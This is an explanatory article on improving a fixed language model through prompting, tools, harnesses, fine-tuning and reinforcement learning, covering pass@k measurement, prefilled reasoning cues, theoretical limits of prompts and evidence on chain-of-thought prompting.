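# Improving a fixed language model: prompting, tools, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

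## What can be changed about a language model that is already trained?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation of it. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a large body of writing well. After that, there are two broad ways to get better work from the model. One is to leave the weights alone and change the wording of the request, the tools the model can call, or the software that runs it. The other is to train the model further, which changes the weights.

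Either option can raise a model's scores, and the results look alike. If a company's chatbot goes from 30% right answers to 60%, it may have become able to answer questions it never could before, or it may have become more reliable on questions it already answered correctly sometimes. Much of the argument over prompting, tools, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning concerns this difference.

### Weights, tokens and sampling

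Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "learning", for example, could be one token but is more commonly split into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). For the Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The vocabulary is finite (Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens), so the model can assign a probability to every token at each step.

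Call the given text x, the weights θ, and the reply y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) · p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁; θ)

To produce an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop for models of this type. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely tokens, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. The same question can therefore get different answers, and Anthropic warns that this can happen even at a temperature of zero.

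A model has some chance of giving the answer to a question, which may be 99%, 12% or one in a million, so it is a little misleading to ask whether the model "knows" the answer. Sampling settings aside, that chance depends only on x and θ in the formula.

Training sets a model's weights, θ. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of documents (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Companies usually give the models they sell further training. Anthropic says that Claude "is not a bare language model", because the company has already fine-tuned it to be a helpful assistant. A model is fixed when nobody is changing its weights any more, whatever training it has had.

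### One task, five methods

Suppose a haulage company wants a model to answer its staff's questions from internal documents. A driver at the Lyon depot wants to know how many days of paid leave she gets. The answer is 28, but finding it takes two documents: a memo that places the depot under a subsidiary, and that subsidiary's handbook, which has the number. Neither has left the company, so neither was in the model's pre-training data. Without them, the model will probably produce some plausible figure.

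The simplest thing to try is a better prompt. The company can write instructions (answer only from the attached text, cite the page, say so when the text doesn't contain the answer), add a few solved examples, and paste in the documents. How much it can paste depends on the context window, the amount of text a model can refer to while it writes. All of this changes the input x but not the weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the text is in the prompt.

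If the documents run to thousands of pages, the company can add a search tool. The prompt then describes a search function. When the model writes a query in the right format, software runs the search and appends the passages it finds to the context, and the model continues from there. The model itself still only produces tokens. In a common variant, retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches the passages before the model starts writing. Both methods add outside text to x and leave the weights unchanged.

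The Lyon question shows why one search may not be enough. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a question about the nationality of a film's director, in which the second query needs a name that only the first search can supply. The company might therefore redesign the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and decides when to stop. A new harness could have the model summarise the memo, write a follow-up query naming the subsidiary, draft an answer, and start again if the cited page does not exist. This changes the program but not the model's weights. Prompting, tool use and harness design overlap, since every harness contains prompts and most run tools. In a comparison of "prompting" with "harness design", the difference is often whether anyone was allowed to edit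 the code as well as the prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, θ. The company collects a few hundred or a few thousand questions with good answers, written by its personnel department or by a stronger model, and trains the model further to make those answers more likely. The prompt, the search tool and the harness can all stay the same. But the result is a different model, and its new weights are used for every later request, including ones that have nothing to do with leave.

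Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but nobody has to write out the answers. The company supplies questions and a way of scoring replies. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each rollout is a complete run that may include several searches. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the reply gives 28 days, or from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Zeng and colleagues describe the usual order, in which the model first learns to imitate examples and then learns from scores.

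An outside company cannot always choose among all five. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its programming interface, though it invites interested customers to ask. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Most customers of such closed models can therefore change only prompts, tools and harnesses. Anyone with enough hardware can still train a downloadable model.

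*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements made after pre-training differently, into tools, prompting, scaffolding (an older word for the harness), better data for fine-tuning, and "solution choice", which means generating several answers and picking one. Its tool category includes models fine-tuned to use a calculator or a browser, so an experiment on tools may also have changed the model's weights, and it helps to check what each experiment kept fixed.

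### Prompts and weights as two sets of adjustable parameters

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a program for rewriting prompts automatically, provides a framework that covers most of these changes. It treats an AI system as a set of modules, each a call to a language model with its own prompt and weights, and a control flow that decides which module runs when and what it receives. Π is the collection of all the prompts, and Θ is the collection of all the weights. For each task, a metric μ scores the system's output from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference such as a correct answer, a rubric or a set of software tests. The problem is to find the Π and Θ that give the highest expected μ over the tasks of interest, within a fixed budget of rollouts.

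In the haulage company's system, one module might write search queries and another the final answer. Π is then two short sets of instructions, Θ is the weights of the model behind each module (possibly the same model for both), and μ is 1 if the answer is 28 days and 0 otherwise. An optimiser can keep Θ fixed and search over Π, as GEPA does, or keep Π fixed and adjust Θ, as reinforcement learning normally does. Both approaches optimise the same score on the same tasks, so researchers can compare them directly.

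In this scheme, the designer fixes the control flow in advance, and it belongs to neither collection. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, allow it to change. They describe a system as a model M and a harness H, and define harness optimisation as revising H to maximise the expected score while M stays the same. H includes everything in the system except the weights: the prompts, context handling, tool calls and the code that connects them.

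### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

A system may answer the same question differently on different tries, so the field uses two measures. *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks, and is what people usually mean by accuracy. *pass@k*, also called coverage, is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts.

One could measure pass@8 by making eight attempts at each task and checking whether any of them worked, but the result would be noisy. The estimator now in general use comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Now imagine drawing k of those n attempts at random, without putting any back. The chance that every one of them is a failure is C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose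 b things from a. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of this estimate over its tasks. When a task has fewer than k failures, any draw of k must contain a success, so the estimate is 1.

On the Lyon question, 2 of the 16 attempts were right. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%. For k = 8, there are 3,003 ways to choose eight attempts from the 14 failures and 12,870 ways to choose eight from all 16. The ratio is 0.233, so pass@8 is 1 − 0.233, or about 77%.

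Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which avoids the combinatorics, gives a biased result. For the measured 12.5%, the result is about 66%. It is too low on average because the measured rate is a noisy estimate of the true rate and the curve flattens as p rises, so an underestimate of p lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

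A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work, and Chen and colleagues advise choosing the temperature separately for each k. Both measures therefore describe a model with a particular prompt, harness and sampling setup, rather than the weights alone.

For systems that use tools, we also need to define what counts as one attempt. Zhai and colleagues add a second number, T, the maximum number of rounds of interaction with the environment in each attempt, and write the measure as pass@(k, T). With T = 0, it reduces to ordinary pass@k. With T = 1, the system can search only once per attempt. However many attempts it makes, it can answer the Lyon question only by luck, because it can never use the subsidiary's name in a second query.

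### Repeated attempts need a way to choose

The driver wants one answer, so a pass@8 of 77% does not mean she gets the right one 77% of the time. If the software makes eight attempts and gives her one of them at random, her chance of seeing "28" is 12.5%, the same as if it had tried once.

Coverage is thus an upper limit: the score a system would get if someone who already knew which attempt was best picked it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) treats repeated sampling as two problems, coverage and precision, where precision is how often the correct attempts can be found among the rest. Finding the correct attempts is easy for formal proofs, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each one mechanically. It is nearly as easy for programs that have software tests, though a test examines only the cases somebody thought to write down, so wrong code can still pass.

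Most questions have no such checker. A common substitute is a majority vote over the final answers, which picks the right answer only if it is more common than any single wrong one. If the 14 wrong attempts at the Lyon question give 14 different numbers, the two that agree on 28 win, but if nine of them give 25, the vote returns 25, and a thousand more attempts will only make that result more certain. Another substitute is a model trained to score answers, which helps only if its scores are accurate. The company could also have its harness check that the cited page contains the cited number. That would catch invented numbers, but it would pass an answer taken from the wrong subsidiary's handbook.

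### Elicitation, expansion and support

*Elicitation* makes a model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. *Expansion* lets it solve tasks that it did not solve before in any realistic number of attempts. Both terms come from Kim and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues make much the same distinction between "efficiency improvement" and "capability expansion".

Pass@1 cannot separate the two. Consider a test of 100 questions on which some change to the system lifts pass@1 from 30% to 60%, and two ways it could have come about:

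| What happened | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@16 before | pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question had a 30% chance of a right answer and now has 60% | 30% | 60% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 30 questions always came out right and 70 never did; now 60 always do and 40 never | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The gain in the top row is pure elicitation, and anyone with a good way of choosing among 16 attempts could already get almost all of it from the old system. In the bottom row, the new system answers 30 questions that the old one would not have answered correctly with any number of retries. In a worse case, pass@1 can rise while coverage falls, because the system becomes reliable on 60 questions but can no longer answer the other 40, which it used to get right occasionally.

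Total coverage can also hide changes, since it stays the same if training leads a model to solve ten new questions and fail ten it used to solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the two systems question by question, counting the questions that both solve, that only the trained system solves, that only the original solves, and that neither solves. Large spending decisions depend on these counts. If training mostly makes the model succeed more often on questions it could already solve, the original model limits what training can achieve, and the effort should go into pre-training. Better reinforcement learning is worth investing in if training adds new successes. Researchers still disagree about which of these happens.

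The dispute is often framed in terms of *support*, the set of outputs to which a model gives a probability above zero. Taken literally, this definition is almost useless here, because it implies that no method ever expands a model's support. The last step of a language model turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero for a finite score. Wu and colleagues point out that every token, and therefore every finite reply, has some probability unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. Brown and colleagues conclude that any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

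In the practical version, Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible when the model's chance of a correct reply, under the sampling settings in use, exceeds a stated threshold ε. Researchers cannot observe that chance directly, so they have the model attempt the question n times and record whether at least one attempt succeeds.

Even then, a model can find the right answer by luck. A model that has read nothing and guesses at random, with equal probability, among 16 plausible numbers of leave days has a pass@16 of 64% on the Lyon question. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing would give nearly 100%. Coverage at large k is most informative when a right answer is hard to reach by accident, as with a program or a proof, or when someone also checks the reasoning.

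Whether a task counts as "never solved in k attempts" also depends heavily on k. A system with a 2% chance of success on some task will fail 16 times running about 72% of the time. Suppose a new prompt raises the chance to 30%. A researcher who tried the old system 16 times will probably record an expansion, while one who tried it 1,000 times will almost certainly record elicitation, though the model is the same. Wu and colleagues give the bound that applies after n failures and no success: with 95% confidence, the true chance is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 16 attempts that is 17%, which rules out very little. For 8,192 attempts it is 0.037%. The realistic number of attempts depends on the use. A driver asking about her leave will try once or twice, whereas a program that searches for proofs overnight, with a checker to sort them, can make thousands of attempts.

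## How does a prompt change what a fixed model does, and where does its power end?

A prompt only changes the text that a fixed model's probabilities depend on. This is called conditioning, and it is the only way that instructions, examples, pasted documents and search results affect the reply.

The part of a reply that is already written conditions the rest in the same way. Split a reply into its opening words, c, and the rest, y. Its probability is then

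p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the chance that the model begins this way, and the second is the chance that it then continues with y. Rewriting the prompt changes both. A developer who can write into the reply can also supply the opening and let the model continue from it, which is called prefilling. Prefilling raises the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

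In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) asked the base model Olmo-3-7B how many students attend a school where two-thirds of them, 834 students, take music. When the reply began with a new line and the word "Answer", the model gave 1,002 and stopped. When it began with a blank line and "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the correct total, 1,251.

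A model's overall accuracy is therefore the average of its accuracy with each opening, weighted by how often it uses that opening. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Olmo began 29% of its replies with a blank line and got 71.6% of those right. It began 56% with a single line break (24.8% right) and 15% in some other way (45.6% right). The weighted average is 41.5%. If the blank line causes the better answers, rather than just appearing more often on easier problems, forcing it every time should raise the average to near 70%.

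### Examples as evidence about the task

Examples in a prompt also condition the model, and one account treats them as evidence about which task the user means. Suppose a prompt lists cities with numbers, starting with "Lyon: 4, Bordeaux: 8". The numbers might be letter counts or arbitrary codes from some company's files. Suppose a reader initially gives letter counting a 1% chance and arbitrary digits 99%. If the task is letter counting, each example was certain to come out as it did. If the digits are arbitrary, each example had a one in ten chance of doing so. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting chances by these figures and rescales the results to add up to one, so the chance of letter counting rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. The examples only identified the task, since the reader could already count letters.

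Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why a network trained to predict text should behave like this reader. Their training data comes from many sources, or tasks, τ. The network gets a sequence from one source at a time, with no label, and training reduces its error on each next token. The predictor with the lowest average error is a weighted mixture:

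p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, τ) · p(τ | text so far)

where the sum runs over all the tasks. A network that comes close to the lowest possible error must come close to this mixture, and it updates the weights of the mixture as it reads, without any change to its own weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The account is a "meta-learning" one because training on many tasks produces a predictor that adapts quickly to the task at hand.

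A long enough prompt can therefore make an ideal predictor almost as good as a specialist at a single task, provided that task had some weight in training. If the task had no weight, the prompt can't help, because multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero. The probabilities of the familiar tasks must still add up to one, so the model ends up treating the prompt as whichever of them fits it best, even if the fit is poor.

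Genewein and colleagues tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal answer. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin with a random bias. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for such data gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). A prefix of 98 flips with 19 heads makes this probability 0.2, and a few more flips hardly change it. A prompt can therefore specialise the predictor to a coin that lands heads a fifth of the time.

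A blend of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, is harder. The ideal predictor starts at a 50% chance of heads and moves most of the way to 20% or 80% after two or three flips. No prefix of flips produces this behaviour in a predictor trained on random coins. A balanced prefix, for example, only makes it more certain that the coin is fair.

The experiments included soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors tuned by training and fed to the network in place of word vectors. They need not correspond to any text. A prompt made of ordinary tokens is called a hard prompt. On the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors gave optimal predictions, which none of the 64 possible six-flip prefixes did. On the blend of two coins, no hard or soft prefix was enough. Lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors didn't help, but retraining all the weights did.

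"Absent from training" has a narrow meaning here. Predicting flips of a coin with a bias of 0.2137 is not a new task for these networks, even if that exact bias never came up in training. Answering the driver's question about leave at the Lyon depot is not a new task for a language model either. The model hasn't seen the handbook, but it has learned to find a number in a document, so a prompt can supply the missing fact. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as new for a large commercial model, whose training mixture is unknown, and that real networks only approximate the ideal predictor. They cite supporting experiments by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in which tuned prefixes could bring out skills that a model already had but could not teach it new ones.

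### Two fixed tokens, 42% to 78%

Wang and colleagues looked for openings that would make a base model reason well, without using an answer key. First they ranked openings of up to two tokens by how likely the model was to produce them, averaged over 100 training problems, and kept the top 20. Then they prefilled each of the 20, sampled 16 replies to each of 30 problems, and measured how far the final answers agreed using entropy, which is 0 bits if all 16 answers match and 4 bits if all 16 differ. They chose the opening with the lowest average entropy.

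For Olmo-3-7B, the winning opening was a full stop and a blank line (together one token) followed by "Okay". The full stop is there because the prompt's last sentence lacked one. Agreement was a good guide to accuracy here, although it doesn't guarantee it. When the team later scored 500 openings against the correct answers, the most accurate beat the chosen one by only 1.1 percentage points.

The table compares the base model, the same model with the two tokens prefilled, and a version the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. AMC and AIME are mathematics contests with harder problems than GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic. HumanEval tests programming.

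| Benchmark | pass@1, no cue | pass@1, cue | pass@1, after reinforcement learning | pass@16, no cue | pass@16, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 51.9% | 56.6% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 90.8% | 93.9% |

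On MATH-500, the two tokens did slightly better than reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, because the base model had already reached 94%. This is nearly pure elicitation, because the cue contains no mathematics, examples or instructions. A different cue, "Alright" followed by a comma, raised the larger Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, matching its reinforcement-learned version. On the AMC and AIME contests, the reinforcement-learned Olmo still did better than the base model with the cue, so the cue doesn't account for all of the gain from reinforcement learning.

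The cue still accounts for much of the effect of reinforcement learning. In the team's own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the chance of Olmo opening with it from 14% to 65%. The team also had one model write the opening and another finish the reply. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued the trained model's openings, while the trained model scored 43.7% when it continued the base model's.

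The cue made replies longer, from about 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700, but length alone doesn't explain its benefit. Some other openings produced replies twice as long as the cue's but scored lower than the model did with no cue. Ten openings that contained random tokens scored between 27% and 47%. When the team cut all replies off at the same length, cued replies scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. To match one cued reply by majority vote, the uncued model needed nine replies and 6.7 times as many tokens.

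More elaborate wording did worse. GEPA, the automatic prompt rewriter, wrote openings for the same models and had access to the correct answers. For Olmo it wrote "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0%. For Qwen it wrote 64 tokens about structure, principles and verification, which scored 79.3%, against 86.6% for the two-token cue. Each model had only one run, so this is weak evidence about GEPA in general. A human reader would probably have picked GEPA's openings too.

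How well the method works depends heavily on the model. None of the openings tested worked on Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed at 2% or below on the same prompt. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 18.7%, and adding a cue to the examples lowered it. Models that already reason by default gained almost nothing. Olmo's "Think" version scored 96.5% without the cue and 96.4% with it.

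### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

To find out why the word is "Okay", Wang and colleagues checked Olmo's training data, which its developers have published. Late in pre-training, in a stage called mid-training, Olmo was trained on about 149,000 synthetic reasoning traces, which are model-written solutions with the reasoning spelled out, and 83% of them start with "Okay". This was only a correlation, so the team edited the data and trained the model again.

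They started from a copy of Olmo saved before mid-training and trained it in three separate runs, each on 10 billion tokens with the same data order and random seed. The first run used the original text. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the third, they kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short quiz items. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with each word prefilled after a blank line. The scores are lower than before because the full model had ten times as much mid-training.

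| Opening | Original text | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, and "Okay" moved to quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

With the original data, a reply that began with "Chicken" tended to turn into a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and factored it. The word still meant a bird or a food in ordinary sentences. After the last edit, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of answering the one it was given. A renaming run on the full 100 billion tokens gave the same result at higher accuracy, with "Chicken" at 76.9%. Similar edits to a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, also gave the same result.

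Editing the mid-training text also changes how well instructions in the prompt work. The team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout that text. The score with "Think duck duck goose" then rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, while the score with "Think step by step" rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. These scores are low, but the nonsense instruction did at least as well as the sensible one.

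So a good part of a prompt's power comes from the training data, where certain words tended to come before certain kinds of text. This fits the Bayesian account if we treat an opening as evidence about the kind of document, with "Answer:" suggesting a quiz key and "Okay" suggesting someone thinking aloud. When the team compared the model's internal activations with those for training documents, "Okay" moved the activations towards those for the reasoning traces, and "Answer" moved them towards those for short question-and-answer texts.

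Having opened the traces only partly explains why a word works. "Okay" kept working after the team removed it from mid-training, although the model's chance of choosing it unprompted fell from 15% to about one in two million. It had already helped before mid-training, so some of its effect must come from ordinary text. "Hmm" opened only 13 of the 149,000 traces but still scored 30.4% on the original mix, nearly as high as "Okay". The effect seems to spread between words that people use in similar ways. Accuracy without any cue also rose after the renaming, from 13.8% to 23.3%, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the word "chicken".

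Such associations can be fragile. Accuracy was about 70% when the team inserted "Okay" at the start of a reply's first or second paragraph, but 30% or less when they inserted it at the third paragraph or later, which was below the score with no insertion. Punctuation mattered even more in a safety test, where Olmo gave harmful answers to a set of unsafe requests 0.2% of the time when its reply began with the full stop, blank line and "Okay", and 42.4% of the time when it began with "Okay" and a comma on the same line.

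### Counting prompts

Short prompts can't make a fixed model do everything, because there are far fewer short prompts than possible behaviors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A test of 400 yes/no questions has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible answer keys. If the model always picks its most likely answer, each prompt produces exactly one key. Prompts of 20 tokens can therefore produce at most one in 10²⁶ of the possible keys, whatever the model.

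This matters less than it seems, because nearly all those keys are patternless strings of yes and no that nobody would want. A useful key follows from a rule or from facts, and the weights may already contain what the model needs to produce it. The count also gives only a minimum prompt length. Twenty-six tokens would be enough to give every key its own prompt, but no real model maps prompts to keys that neatly.

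Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove several stronger results about text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They define a task as a finite list of questions and answers, and put the same prompt in front of every question. They count the task as solved if the model gives the correct answers a high enough average probability.

Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard. Checking a given prompt is easy, since it only requires running the model and computing the score. But an algorithm that could quickly find the best prompt for every model and task could also solve a family of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. They show this by building a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) for which finding a good prompt amounts to solving such a puzzle. The result holds even for a task with a single question.

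NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a search on a real model can still be easy. Wang and colleagues needed 20 candidates and 30 problems to get within about a point of the best of 500 openings. But nobody knows how much better the best possible opening is, and GEPA, which had access to the answers, missed a two-token opening that scored 11 points higher than its own. A disappointing result from a prompt search is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do.

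Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, prompts cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers if prompt length grows no faster than some fixed power of answer length. The proof uses two questions whose answers must differ. Long answers need long prompts, but as the prompt grows, the model's outputs for the two questions become more alike, until it can't get both right. But if the answers have a maximum length and the designer knows the questions in advance, the designer can build a transformer that prompts can steer to nearly any answers.

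### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues show that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the answer's average probability per token. The prompt's influence fades as the reply gets longer, because it makes up a smaller share of the text the model reads. They conclude that phrases such as "Please solve the problem step by step" won't enable a model to write long proofs that it otherwise couldn't, and they suggest putting the proof's main techniques in the prompt.

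The theorem is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Prefilling Olmo's cue raises the chance of that opening from 14% to 100%, which makes every reply that starts with it about seven times as likely. Spread over 6,700 tokens, this changes the average log-probability per token by only 0.0003. That is almost no change by the theorem's measure, yet accuracy rose from 42% to 78%. A short prompt can decide which path a long reply takes at the start, and the model's own words then keep it on that path. But a short prompt can't make one particular long text likely when the model assigns it low probability at every step.

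Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt is long enough, the model gives almost the same probabilities to an answer for any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The required length depends on constants of the particular model, which they don't calculate for any commercial system. In one version of the theorem, the prompt must be longer than the answer's length raised to some power above two. For a 1,000-token answer, that means more than a million tokens if the constant is around one. Weights that focus attention sharply on the question raise the threshold further, so the theorem doesn't explain why a model might overlook something in a 50,000-token prompt.

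Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for transformers they built for the purpose.

Another of their results concerns prompts that work on the examples used to choose them and fail on new ones. With N examples, a vocabulary of T tokens and prompts of up to L tokens, the success rate on the examples differs from the true rate by at most

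(√(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ))) / √N

with probability 1 − δ. For a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the gap below 10 percentage points takes about 183,000 examples. Hardly anyone tunes a prompt on that many. The number is so high because the guarantee covers all 10⁹⁴ prompts at once, including those that fit the examples by accident. Choosing among 20 plausible candidates is much safer, and Olmo's cue, chosen on 30 mathematics problems, also worked on programming.

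### How much a prompt can store

The counting argument doesn't apply directly to soft prompts, because a vector can take infinitely many values. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) address this in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. They use the fact that, for inputs of limited size, there is a limit to how fast a transformer's output can change as its input changes, so two prompts that are close enough together give nearly the same outputs. One can therefore divide the space of prompts into a finite number of small regions and compare that number with the number of clearly different sets of answers.

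They conclude that the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Beyond that number, the share of possible answer sets that some prompt can produce shrinks exponentially. Soft prompts have the same limit, so for long prompts they can beat text by at most a constant factor. No clever encoding will store facts in a prompt fundamentally better than writing them out as a list.

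Meyer and colleagues also prove a ceiling that no prompt can exceed, however long it is. They present this as the first formal proof that models get worse as prompts get longer, which users had already noticed. But the ceiling is extremely high. It grows roughly as (2Lr)ᵈ, where L limits how strongly the output responds to the input, r is the size of the largest token vector and d is the number of dimensions in each vector. BERT-base, a small model from 2018, has d = 768 and r of about 30, so with L = 1 the ceiling would be above 10¹³⁰⁰ pairs. Real models have trouble with long prompts far below that ceiling, so the cause must be something else.

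### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Other theorems seem to imply the opposite. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any desired accuracy, there is a single transformer that can approximate any reasonably smooth function from sequences to sequences when given the right soft prompt. Yu and colleagues cite a proof by Qiu and colleagues (2025) that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that one fixed transformer, given the right prompt, can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

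These proofs are consistent with the limits because the mathematician gets to choose the transformer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues divide the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite, though enormous, number of functions to imitate. They number the functions and build a transformer that contains all of them, and the prompt is the number of the function to run. Qiu and colleagues build a transformer that runs programs, and the prompt is the program. In both cases the ability is in the weights, and the prompt specifies what to run.

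The prompts required are also far too long to be practical. Meyer and colleagues calculated that, under a later universality proof by Hu and colleagues (2025), memorising just two short question-and-answer pairs would take a prompt more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ units long. By comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The results place much tighter limits on prompting when the transformer is given in advance. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, for a single-layer transformer there are data sets of just two examples that no prompt can make it memorise, however long the prompt and even if it is soft. Meyer and colleagues extend this to weaker conditions. Commercial models have dozens of layers, so this result doesn't directly apply to them.

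Soft prompts can do some things that text prompts cannot. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could make even an untrained transformer, with random weights, predict coin flips almost optimally, although the predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning. The network had learned no task for the prompt to select, so the vectors must have worked by driving its internal activations directly. But tuning such vectors requires access to the inside of the model. Customers of a closed model can send only ordinary inputs such as text, so the limits on text prompts still apply to them.

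A real language model has learned many procedures in training, including some ability to follow new instructions step by step, so it differs from both a single layer and a purpose-built program runner. The theorems don't establish which tasks these procedures cover, but they do show that prompting can't make up for everything a model might lack. The only way to find out whether prompting works for a particular model and task is to try prompts and measure the results.

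## When does prompting help, and does it matter less as models improve?

In 2022, two groups found that language models did better at arithmetic and logic when prompted to write out their working before answering, a technique that became known as chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples before the question, while Kojima and colleagues just added "Let's think step by step". Both groups reported that large models gained and small ones didn't. Wei's team saw gains only from about 100 billion parameters (weights) upwards, and most of its models below 10 billion got worse. By 2025, however, the usual claim was that the technique helps older and smaller models most and does little for the newest. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2022 claims and many later ones.

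Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) argued this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using eight commercial models and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 25 times under each of three conditions: the instruction "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking", the instruction "Think step by step", and no instruction.

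Five of the models were ordinary chat models. Prompting them to think step by step, rather than answer directly, raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but by only 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance. The other three were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before replying. The prompt raised their accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the prompt, replies took 20–80% longer from the reasoning models and 35–600% longer from the chat models.

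Consistency also fell, though the average didn't show it. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%. A small drop in accuracy per attempt is enough to cause this. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, and at 97% that chance drops to 47%.

When given no instruction, many of the chat models still wrote out some reasoning. Part of the measured gain from "Think step by step" therefore comes from the comparison condition, where telling models not to think made them perform worse.

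### Expert personas

The same group also tested the popular advice to begin a prompt with something like "You are a world-class physics expert". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with a range of personas, again with 25 attempts per question. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably helped any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On 300 questions from a second test, MMLU-Pro, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, gaining 8.9 points with the engineering persona.

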